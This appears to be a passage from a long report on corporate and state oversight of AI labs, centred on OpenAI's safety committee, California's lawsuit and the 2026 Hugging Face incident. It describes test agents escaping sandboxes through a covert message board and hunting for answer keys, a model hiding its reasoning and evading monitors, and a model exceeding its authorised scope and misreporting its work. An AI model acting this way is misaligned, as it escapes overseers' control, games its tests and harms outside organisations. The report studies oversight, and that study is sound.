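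Outsiders can ask an attorney general to act, but they usually can't force one to. In April 2025, more than 50 organisations petitioned California's attorney general to halt OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025). Later that month, ten former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the restructuring, as the Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker* reports. The economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, all Nobel laureates, supported them. The attorneys general allowed the restructuring anyway, with conditions.

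Attorneys general have the most influence over a company while it needs something from them. OpenAI wanted to restructure without a court fight, so the two states could ask for a committee with the power to halt releases. Once the deal closed, they had to find a breach, open an investigation or rely on persuasion. Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, promised at the time to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked him to revisit the deal, arguing that evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman showed OpenAI abandoning its mission for profit. This is an advocate's interpretation, from groups that had opposed the deal from the start.

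Attorneys general are also politicians with limited staff and other priorities. California has a financial interest in the industry's success. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn a multibillion-dollar state deficit into a surplus. That interest might have made Attorney General Bonta reluctant to act, but he still sued OpenAI.

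Anthropic is not a charity, so an attorney general who wanted to intervene there would have to use the laws that apply to any business. California eventually used such laws against OpenAI as well.

### California's lawsuit of November 2026

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. His office announced a subpoena at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and he sued on 16 November. Reuters describes the case as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

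The California Attorney General's Office's complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, names both the Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. The first of its two legal grounds is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, when it had removed safeguards from them and missed signs that they had escaped. The second ground is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the danger unsafe testing poses to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value.

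Neither ground depends on the 2025 memorandum or the safety committee, and the complaint's opening account of the case does not mention them. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying *Politico*, had earlier linked the investigation to the "binding agreement" that Bonta had signed and to its committee. He probably had good reasons to choose other laws. The break-in happened during testing, whereas the memorandum's clearest power concerns releases. To rely on the memorandum, he would also have had to show that OpenAI broke a promise about the committee. The unfair competition law also lets him seek penalties. The memorandum could still be evidence of OpenAI's assurances to the state.

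Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He accuses the company of "stonewalling" by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also claims OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. No court has ruled on these allegations, and the 80 cases are incidents OpenAI reported, not confirmed attacks on other organisations.

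OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he points to the company's published technical reports, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) reports that he also told reporters OpenAI had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe. The state disputes this, citing an agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics site in June.

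Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own systems. This gives OpenAI a weak legal defence, since a company can't usually excuse a misleading statement by showing that its competitors have the same problem. It may still persuade the public that OpenAI is no worse than its rivals.

### What the state could win

California wants an order that OpenAI make its testing safe, the return of money obtained unfairly, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation.

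| If the court counted | Number (illustrative) | Penalty per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each misleading statement to the public | 500 | $1.25 million |
| Each Californian whom the statements misled | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

The first two amounts would be negligible for OpenAI. Judges have some discretion over how to count, so the third is possible in principle, though a judge would probably hesitate to impose it. Any penalty on the Foundation would come from charitable money, which the same Attorney General is supposed to protect.

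An order to change OpenAI's practices could therefore matter more than the penalties. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring of AI agents and other safeguards. He also thinks discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. The most useful evidence for judging the safety committee would be its minutes and any warnings it received before July. Myrow adds that the public may never see such records if the parties settle before trial.

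A settlement could still strengthen the committee. For instance, California might ask OpenAI to report every loss of control to the committee within a day, or to get the committee's consent before testing models without safeguards. The state obtained the committee's existing powers through a negotiated deal, so this would be consistent with its past approach.

In its own lawsuit, the Florida Attorney General's Office has tried to put pressure on Altman as well as the company by seeking to hold him personally liable for harm to Floridians. California has not named him. A chief executive who might have to pay personally has a stronger reason to listen to a safety board, but also a stronger reason to keep troubling information away from anyone who might write it down.

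### What the safety statutes add

None of the main AI safety laws in California, New York or the European Union gives a safety board the power to veto a release. They mostly require companies to publish safety rules, follow them and report accidents.

| Rule | What the company must do | Enforcement | What a safety board gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | Nothing directly, but the state can enforce a role that the framework gives it |
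| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Attorney General; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | The same |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Nothing directly |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | Give a board committee or other independent body the task of overseeing these risks | The Commission considers the code when it enforces the Act | A task and a claim to resources, but no veto |

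SB 53 could help enforce a safety committee's decisions, because it requires large developers to describe their internal governance in a published framework and makes breaking that framework a violation. If a company's framework said that no model may be released without the safety committee's consent, releasing one without consent would expose the company to a fine. Under corporation law alone, the same breach might matter only to the board. So far, developers have kept much more discretion for themselves. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 sends material changes to the committee "for oversight", a promise the company could keep by showing the committee a change, even if every member objected.

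SB 53 also lets a company change its published commitments without anyone else's approval, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A $1 million fine is small compared with the revenue from a leading model. The embarrassment of an official finding against the company may well deter it more than the fine does.

Illinois has taken up audits. An auditor could help a safety board more than a publication duty does, because she produces evidence that management didn't write, but she doesn't give the board any more voting power. The important questions about an audit law are whether the auditor reports to the directors or only to management, and whether a bad finding stops a release or is only filed. The same questions apply to a proposal in Congress that, according to Reuters, would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

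The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring a safety board. Under the code, signatories should assign oversight of systemic risk to a specific board committee or another suitable independent body, and ensure that those responsible have enough people, money, information and computing power. These resources address the weakness that Aghion and Tirole identified, since a committee with its own analysts is less likely to approve what it receives without scrutiny. However, the power to keep a model off the market belongs to the Commission, which can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

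### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Several signatories had no dedicated safety committee of directors, so the promise could lead to new ones.

But the accord is not binding, as NPR notes. A company that never set up its committee, or filled it with executives' friends, would be breaking a promise to the President but not the law. He could still punish the company, for example by withholding government contracts, which may matter more to some companies than a $1 million fine. Such pressure depends on what the President wants at the time, and Donald Trump has said he doesn't want to slow the industry down.

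A company that cites the accord as proof of oversight should be able to produce the resolution that created its committee. If the resolution lets the committee only review and advise, the accord gives it no further powers. A company could make its voluntary promise enforceable by including the committee's powers in the framework it publishes under SB 53. Journalists could ask each signatory whether it plans to do so.

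### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had more formal authority in November 2023 than its safety committee has now. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole business, and investors had no vote on its members. Its six members were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the outsiders Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Their four votes were enough, and they didn't need approval from stockholders or a court.

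The decision held for less than a week. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

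The directors still had the legal right to refuse Altman's return. If they had refused, they might have kept control of a company with almost no staff, while the people who knew how to build its models carried on at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control. Under this pressure from the people they depended on, the directors agreed to his return, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board.

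Altman has since said that he was ready to accept his dismissal until others fought it. The *New Yorker* published a different picture in April 2026, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco, and he says his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. He also recalls telling people there to relax because "whatever's gonna happen is gonna happen". Both accounts come partly from Altman, but whatever he intended, his ability to organise shows that a dismissed chief executive can keep some power with the support of staff and investors.

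### Rival readings of November 2023

In *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, an interview with the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, Toner says the board could no longer trust Altman and wasn't getting the information it needed to make sure the company did the right thing. She learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a launch the board could have forbidden if somebody had told it in time. Many people concluded from Altman's dismissal and what followed that a nonprofit board can't control a company worth billions, but the problem Toner describes began long before the dismissal.

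Toner's version has some support from Sutskever, who saw far more of the company than the outside directors did. According to thezvi, the *New Yorker* confirmed that Sutskever had compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Brockman shouldn't run the company. He sent them as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. The public can't read the file, so it can't judge how strong the case was. Toner also has an obvious interest in defending her vote, as Altman has in defending himself.

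The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board and concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. The old directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. On this reading, the decision might have survived if the board had explained it to the staff on the first day, with evidence and a credible successor. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the directors who commissioned the review had just agreed to work with Altman.

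WilmerHale also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner's complaint about missing information is broad enough to include safety, so the two accounts can partly be reconciled. But nobody was trying to stop a particular model, so the episode is an imperfect guide to what would happen if OpenAI's safety committee tried to stop one.

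A halt would probably provoke less resistance than a dismissal did. Employees would keep their jobs, their colleagues and their chief executive, and few would resign over a launch that slipped by a month. A year-long halt would provoke more resistance, particularly if rivals kept releasing models and the value of employees' shares fell. The committee would then need staff to believe its reasons, which it could explain more easily if it had its own analysts and permission to speak publicly.

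Toner says hardly anyone controls the big AI companies today. She wants companies to disclose how they make decisions and what risks they see, and to let independent auditors check whether they do what they claim, but she doesn't ask for stronger boards.

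## Checking whether the powers have been used

Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified under oath that the committee has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He did not name the models. Nothing public shows that the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Management announced the training pauses that followed, the release of Astra, and the shelving of Astra's successor without attributing any of these decisions to the committee.

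### What silence can mean

A board that has never visibly stopped a model may be too weak to stop one. It may also work in private, by asking for another test and getting it. Managers may drop doubtful plans before the board sees them because they expect the board to object. Or nobody may have told the board there was a problem. Each explanation would leave different evidence inside the company.

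| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The power is weak | The board saw bad test results and objected, and the launch went ahead anyway | The board stopped a launch that management wanted |
| The board acts in private | Dated requests in the minutes; launches that slipped after a board review | Minutes that record presentations but no requests |
| Management acts first | Messages in which managers change a plan because they expect the board to object | Managers made the same changes before the board existed |
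| Nobody told the board | Staff knew of a failure that the board's papers omit | A dated briefing on the failure |

Routine launches provide little evidence of whether a board works. Suppose a working board would object to one release in ten and a weak board to none. The chance that the working board objects to none of n releases is 0.9ⁿ, which is 35% for ten releases. That record is therefore only about three times as likely with the weak board.

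A board's failure to act is more informative when the board knew of a danger. If a working board would act in nine emergencies out of ten and a weak one in only one, then a failure to act is nine times as likely from the weak board. These rates are invented, and the comparison assumes that both boards knew about the emergency. An outsider should therefore look for a case where something clearly went wrong, and then find out when the board heard of it.

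### What Kolter told the court

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI and Sam Altman of abandoning the company's charitable mission. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter recalls two occasions when the committee "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and had met no pushback when it used its authority. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, also report the two formal requests.

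Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than listen to presentations. He was under oath, and Musk's lawyers had strong reason to challenge him. But he was describing his own committee's work, and his answer helped OpenAI, a defendant.

His mention of a "final review" also suggests that the committee routinely looks at models, or at least the major ones, before launch. It doesn't show that a launch would wait if the committee never finished its review, so whether a release needs the committee's approval first is still an open question.

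The absence of pushback could mean that management accepts the committee's authority, or that it had little reason to object to the requests, for example because it had doubts about the same models or because the delays lasted only a few days. A committee's power over management is tested only when management badly wants to go ahead, and Kolter's testimony doesn't show whether that has ever happened.

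The quoted testimony leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the two requests:

- which models they concerned, and whether OpenAI later changed those models
- when the committee made them, and in particular whether it did so before or after the restructuring of October 2025
- how long the delays lasted
- what worried the committee
- how many releases it reviewed in all, since two requests in eight reviews would suggest a much more active committee than two in eighty

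The trial was a poor place to get these details, because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as AP reported. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case. The verdict therefore neither confirms nor contradicts what Kolter said about his committee. Musk said he planned to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

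Not For Private Gain calls the testimony encouraging and rates OpenAI "compliant" with its promise that the committee may halt releases. That assessment seems right but limited. The committee has used a power to delay, but no public evidence shows that it has ever ordered a halt against management's wishes.

### Two disputed reviews before 2024

Witnesses at the trial also described attempts to avoid safety reviews before the committee existed. At that time, models were supposed to go before the Deployment Safety Board, a joint review body of OpenAI and Microsoft. Press reports appear to mix two separate stories about the board.

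In the first story, Microsoft made a version of GPT-4 available in India before the joint board had approved it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about a case involving the Deployment Safety Board, apparently this one. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model did not present a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". If staff learn that they can skip a review when a model is harmless, they may skip it again when nobody yet knows whether the model is safe.

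In the second story, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays this from The Verge and doesn't name the model or mention India.

Murati's answer is evidence that Altman misled her about a review. It doesn't establish that the model skipped the review, because she may have checked with the lawyers and sent the model to the board anyway. The India case is evidence that a model was released without approval, but not that Altman lied about it. Neither piece of testimony supports the more serious accusation that comes from merging the two, that Altman invented a legal excuse to launch GPT-4 in India.

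In Murati's account, the threat to the safety board was a claim that it had no say over a particular model. An approval right is of little use if management can decide, without telling the board, that a release doesn't need approval. Kolter's committee could guard against this by asking for a regular list of the models and updates released without review, and who exempted each one.

OpenAI's directors at the time were also badly informed. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, testified that the board lacked "a high degree of confidence that we were informed", according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. Helen Toner told the court she wasn't surprised to learn of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things" (Lopatto, 2026).

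### How the Hugging Face attack developed

The July 2026 attack is the best available test of the committee, because OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. Most of what the public knows about those signs comes from OpenAI's own account, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August.

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, which are computer environments cut off from the internet. AI agents in these sandboxes fetched software packages from a server called Artifactory. In May, some agents that couldn't get files they needed for their tasks began leaving notes for one another on that server. One wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had intended. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw in the server that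 let them reach the internet.

In late June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the server. ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to see the most the models could do. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents were mostly looking for answers to tasks they couldn't solve, and they came to suspect that Hugging Face had the answers.

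### What the committee knew, and when

The table lists the main decisions from May to August. The answers to "Could it have acted?" depend on the assumption that the committee's powers extend to internal testing, which is unclear from the published documents.

| Date (2026) | Event or decision | Was the committee told? | Could it have acted? | Did it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team notices the message board and forbidden internet access | Not known | Yes, if told | No sign of it |
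| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Not known | Yes, if told | No sign of it |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents control the server, take it offline, rebuild it and resume cyber tests | Not known | Yes, if told; it could have asked for a review before the restart | No sign of it |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | No; OpenAI had not noticed | No | No |
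| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the attack; it stops ExploitGym and informs the public | Yes, by 21 July | Yes | It oversaw the review, according to OpenAI |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the models behind most of the attack and stops their training | Probably, through regular briefings | Yes | OpenAI describes no decision by it |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces training pauses | Probably | Yes | OpenAI describes no decision by it |
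| 26–28 August | OpenAI publishes its report, then restarts its largest training run | Probably | Yes | OpenAI mentions a governance review but no demand or approval |

The three early decisions matter most because they came before the damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* stresses the sighting in late May. Agents broke into Hugging Face 46 days later, so even a committee that met monthly could have discussed the sighting before the break-in, if somebody had reported it.

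The advice of 27 June is easier to excuse on procedural grounds. On-call staff deal with alerts all the time, and no company convenes its directors for each one. The alert concerned agents scanning the research network for open connections, which may have looked like normal behaviour for models taking a hacking test. But the responders had also worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and a way into other parts of the network, and that finding should have gone to somebody senior.

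According to the technical report, the existence of the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" on 5 and 6 July, although responders had identified the board nine days earlier. If the finding hadn't reached those leaders, it very probably hadn't reached a committee of outside directors. The committee could have heard another way, such as from a worried researcher, but nothing public suggests that it did.

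The restart of 7 July is the strongest example of a decision the committee should have known about. By then, OpenAI knew that agents had taken administrator control of one of its servers, and it had paused the tests to repair the damage. It fixed the flaws it had found and let the tests resume. Within a day, agents were on the internet again. A two-day pause would have been long enough to call a committee chair and ask whether to continue. OpenAI doesn't identify who approved the restart. It may have been an engineer who thought the problem was solved.

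OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. No independent investigator has published an account of the early decisions. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the sighting in May, the advice of 27 June and the repairs.

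### After the attack

The committee appears in the record only from 21 July. On that day OpenAI (2026) announced strict new controls on its research systems and wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on them. A spokesperson told Fortune (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026) that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". On 28 July OpenAI added that it would go through the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

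A committee can be briefed on controls without deciding on them. According to the technical report, teams from across the company reported regularly to "executive leadership" during the response. The report mentions the committee once, in a closing paragraph about its standing role. In that paragraph, OpenAI also writes that its repairs and investigation have been "subject to review through OpenAI's established safety governance processes". OpenAI doesn't say whether the committee asked for any changes or had to approve the restart of training.

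OpenAI's plan has a similar gap, because it doesn't specify which incidents should reach the committee. The company promises to set out which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, and to clarify who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve its return to service. This is a sensible response to what went wrong in June and July, and it implies that these responsibilities were unclear before. But if the new rules only require staff to tell executives, the committee could again learn of a containment failure from the news.

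Not For Private Gain takes a harsher view in its September 2026 assessment. Because it is a campaign group that called the restructuring a major loss for the public, its conclusions need checking against its sources. Most of its facts about the attack come from OpenAI or from named news reports, including an OpenAI employee's admission that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The group concludes that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, which goes further than what OpenAI itself has admitted but is a reasonable reading of the timeline. It acknowledges that it doesn't know whether the committee had any role in the events beforehand.

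The group is less convincing when it rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. That rule concerns directors' reasons, and the public record doesn't show that any director took part in this decision. A responder who misjudges an alert on a Saturday hasn't put stockholders first. The evidence fits a simpler failure, in which the decision never reached the directors.

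### Part-time members and their staff

Not For Private Gain also argues that the committee lacks the people to do its job. All its members are part-time board members, and the group could find no dedicated staff. Kolter, for instance, also directs Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, as UNB notes.

Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field. If each of the committee's five members gives it one day a week, which is a guess, they would together have the working time of one full-time employee to follow the work of those 200 people.

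Kolter also confirmed at the trial that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role. But his answer suggests that the Foundation's chair sees safety as the company's work.

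The committee has no staff of its own, but it can question OpenAI's 200 safety employees and call on outside experts. This works well when those employees know about a problem and want the committee to hear of it. In June 2026, the employees who knew about the message board didn't get the information even to their own leaders. One analyst employed by the Foundation, with the right to read incident reports as staff file them, might have spotted the 27 June alert or at least asked why the server had gone offline on 5 July.

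That analyst might also have missed it, as several experienced people did. Staff would improve the committee's chances of learning about a danger in time. But they would need access to the incident records, and the agreement governing that access is unpublished. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish specific figures for the committee's money, staff and access to models, so outsiders can track them from year to year. Paul Christiano, who joined the committee after the group made this assessment, adds expertise but doesn't replace a staff.

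### Who paused training and shelved a model

OpenAI slowed down or stopped several projects between July and September 2026. The public statements suggest that management made these decisions, so the decisions are not proof that the company's safety committee works.

| Date (2026) | Decision | Who announced or explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | Pause some reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and hold back the largest run | OpenAI, writing as "we" |
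| 28 August | Restart the largest run | OpenAI, writing as "we" |
| 1 September | Rate Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity | OpenAI; Mia Glaese, vice president of research, briefed reporters |
| 3 September | Release Astra | OpenAI, writing as "we" |
| Late September | Halt training of some of the most advanced models | OpenAI, according to press reports |
| 28 September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems |

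In August, Axios reported the pause and said that many projects involving Astra would stay on hold until they met a tougher security standard. In its September post on the path to Astra's release, OpenAI said it had used the pause to better isolate its training systems and expand monitoring. It restarted the largest run once new requirements were in place. Like the August announcement, the post doesn't mention the committee. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes Glaese, who oversees both research and safety, on the Critical rating.

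Astra's release gave the committee at least two good reasons to ask for a delay. One was that Astra reached the Critical level while OpenAI was still updating its Preparedness Framework. As Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI had written in the framework that it would make the update before any model reached that level. The company was therefore choosing safeguards for its most dangerous model without the finished standard it had promised. Under OpenAI's 2024 announcement, the committee was responsible for approving the safety framework.

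The other reason was that the new model was harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had just presented monitoring this kind of reasoning as one of its main protections against another incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

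OpenAI also had evidence in favor of releasing Astra. In its tests, Astra respected security restrictions much more reliably than the older model. When OpenAI recreated the conditions of the hacking test with tempting targets, the older model went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. A careful committee could have weighed this evidence and approved the release, but the overview doesn't mention the committee, so outsiders don't know whether it did. Anyone checking this launch would also need to search Astra's full system card, the longer safety document OpenAI published with the model.

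OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished product, for safety reasons, which is closer to what people imagine a safety board doing. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The article attributes the decision to the company and doesn't mention the committee. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, citing CNBC, adds that the news came one day before OpenAI's annual developers' conference.

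Management may have shelved the model because it expected the committee to object. That would be a success for the committee, even though it left no trace. But management was also facing an investigation by California's attorney general, weeks of bad press, and a public debate in which Altman had endorsed a slower pace. Any of these could have led a company with no safety committee to make the same decision. An internal message written before the decision, in which someone predicted the committee's reaction, would favour the first explanation.

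A journalist can therefore write that OpenAI paused training and shelved a model, but not that its safety committee did so or that the committee played no part. Kolter said the committee often causes delays simply by asking for more data, and such requests would not appear in a press statement. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a few dates, and its first annual report on its mission, due about a year after the restructuring, would be a natural place for them.

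### Comparable evidence at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a more visible record than OpenAI's committee because it elects directors, and a company has to tell the public who its directors are. But those elections don't show how the trust handled individual models. For that, a reporter can check Anthropic's Risk Reports. If a report justifies going ahead with a model partly because competitors' models are already as dangerous, the trustees should have voted on it, and the reporter can ask when they voted and whether anyone voted no.

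Anthropic also has a test case. In July 2026, it disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident more serious, partly because OpenAI's agents found and exploited unknown flaws to escape, while Anthropic's problem began when an outside vendor set up a test environment wrongly. In both cases, the questions about oversight are when the board's safety and risk committee heard of the break-ins, whether the trustees heard at the same time, and who decided when testing could resume. The CBS News report mentions the incident but does not address these questions.

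At Google DeepMind, management councils have the power to approve releases, so if one rejected a safety case, it would look from outside like an ordinary product delay. Google could make this much clearer by publishing how many safety cases its councils received each year and how many they sent back. These counts wouldn't reveal anything about the models, and OpenAI and Anthropic could publish them too.

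## Scoring oversight and measuring the gap

Several organisations grade AI developers on governance. In one study, OpenAI scored 90% for having a board committee on risk but 35% for governance overall, and another panel of experts gave OpenAI's governance a C. None of these grades measures how far the committee's powers differ from what the public believes or wants. Measuring that requires comparing them one power at a time.

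### How a policy becomes a percentage

The most detailed scores come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies.

The researchers based 65 criteria on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power handle danger. The criteria fall into four groups (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process), each worth a quarter of the total score. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 50% for a decent but incomplete account, and 90% or 100% for a thorough one. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher made the first pass through the governance criteria, and two others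 checked all the scores.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding. Even a company that copied its rivals' best clause on every criterion would get only 54%.

A company that copied the best clauses would score 75% on governance, while the median company scores 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could close much of this gap by adopting existing practices, such as the risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors that banks have had for decades. But some of the methods needed to analyse AI risks may not exist yet.

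The table sets some of their governance scores beside grades from a separate index, the AI Safety Index.

| Company | Board risk committee | Internal audit | All governance criteria | AI Safety Index, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 35% | C |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 50% | 25% | Not graded |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 10% or less | 10% | 16% | F |
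| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 15% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 12% | C- |

### The same score for different powers

OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, both scored 90% for their board committees, but their frameworks give directors different roles. Naver's framework leaves the final decision to the board or its risk management committee. OpenAI's gives its committee "visibility into processes" and the right to review the chief executive's decisions. A company can evidently score well on this criterion by describing a board committee, whether or not the committee makes the final decision.

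OpenAI got its 90% for a fairly weak clause. The score also leaves out the strongest power of OpenAI's committee, the right to halt a release, because that right is in the memorandum with California's attorney general and the study covered only frameworks.

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company follows its own rules, and they usually report to the directors. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving them: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Naver, Cohere and the coding start-up Magic. A zero means only that the framework doesn't mention internal audit. Amazon and NVIDIA almost certainly have internal auditors for their accounts, who may or may not look at AI safety. Microsoft scored 50% for a sentence that places its framework under "independent internal audit", but it is unclear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff followed procedure.

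Similar problems affect other criteria. NVIDIA scored 75% for risk culture, partly because it promises regular safety drills, but the researchers did not check whether it holds them. OpenAI scored 25% for letting staff speak up because its framework doesn't promise to protect them from retaliation, although a separate OpenAI policy does. Scores based on frameworks can therefore overrate a company that breaks its promises and underrate one that makes them in other documents.

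Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both errors, and give the example of xAI, which promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows the same limit. The attack wouldn't have affected OpenAI's score, because the company hadn't changed its Preparedness Framework since April 2025.

SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, which then came second on governance with 38%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so anyone can check whether the scoring was too generous. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, so they don't cover the 2026 rule that the board and the trust must approve some risky releases.

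### What a panel of experts adds

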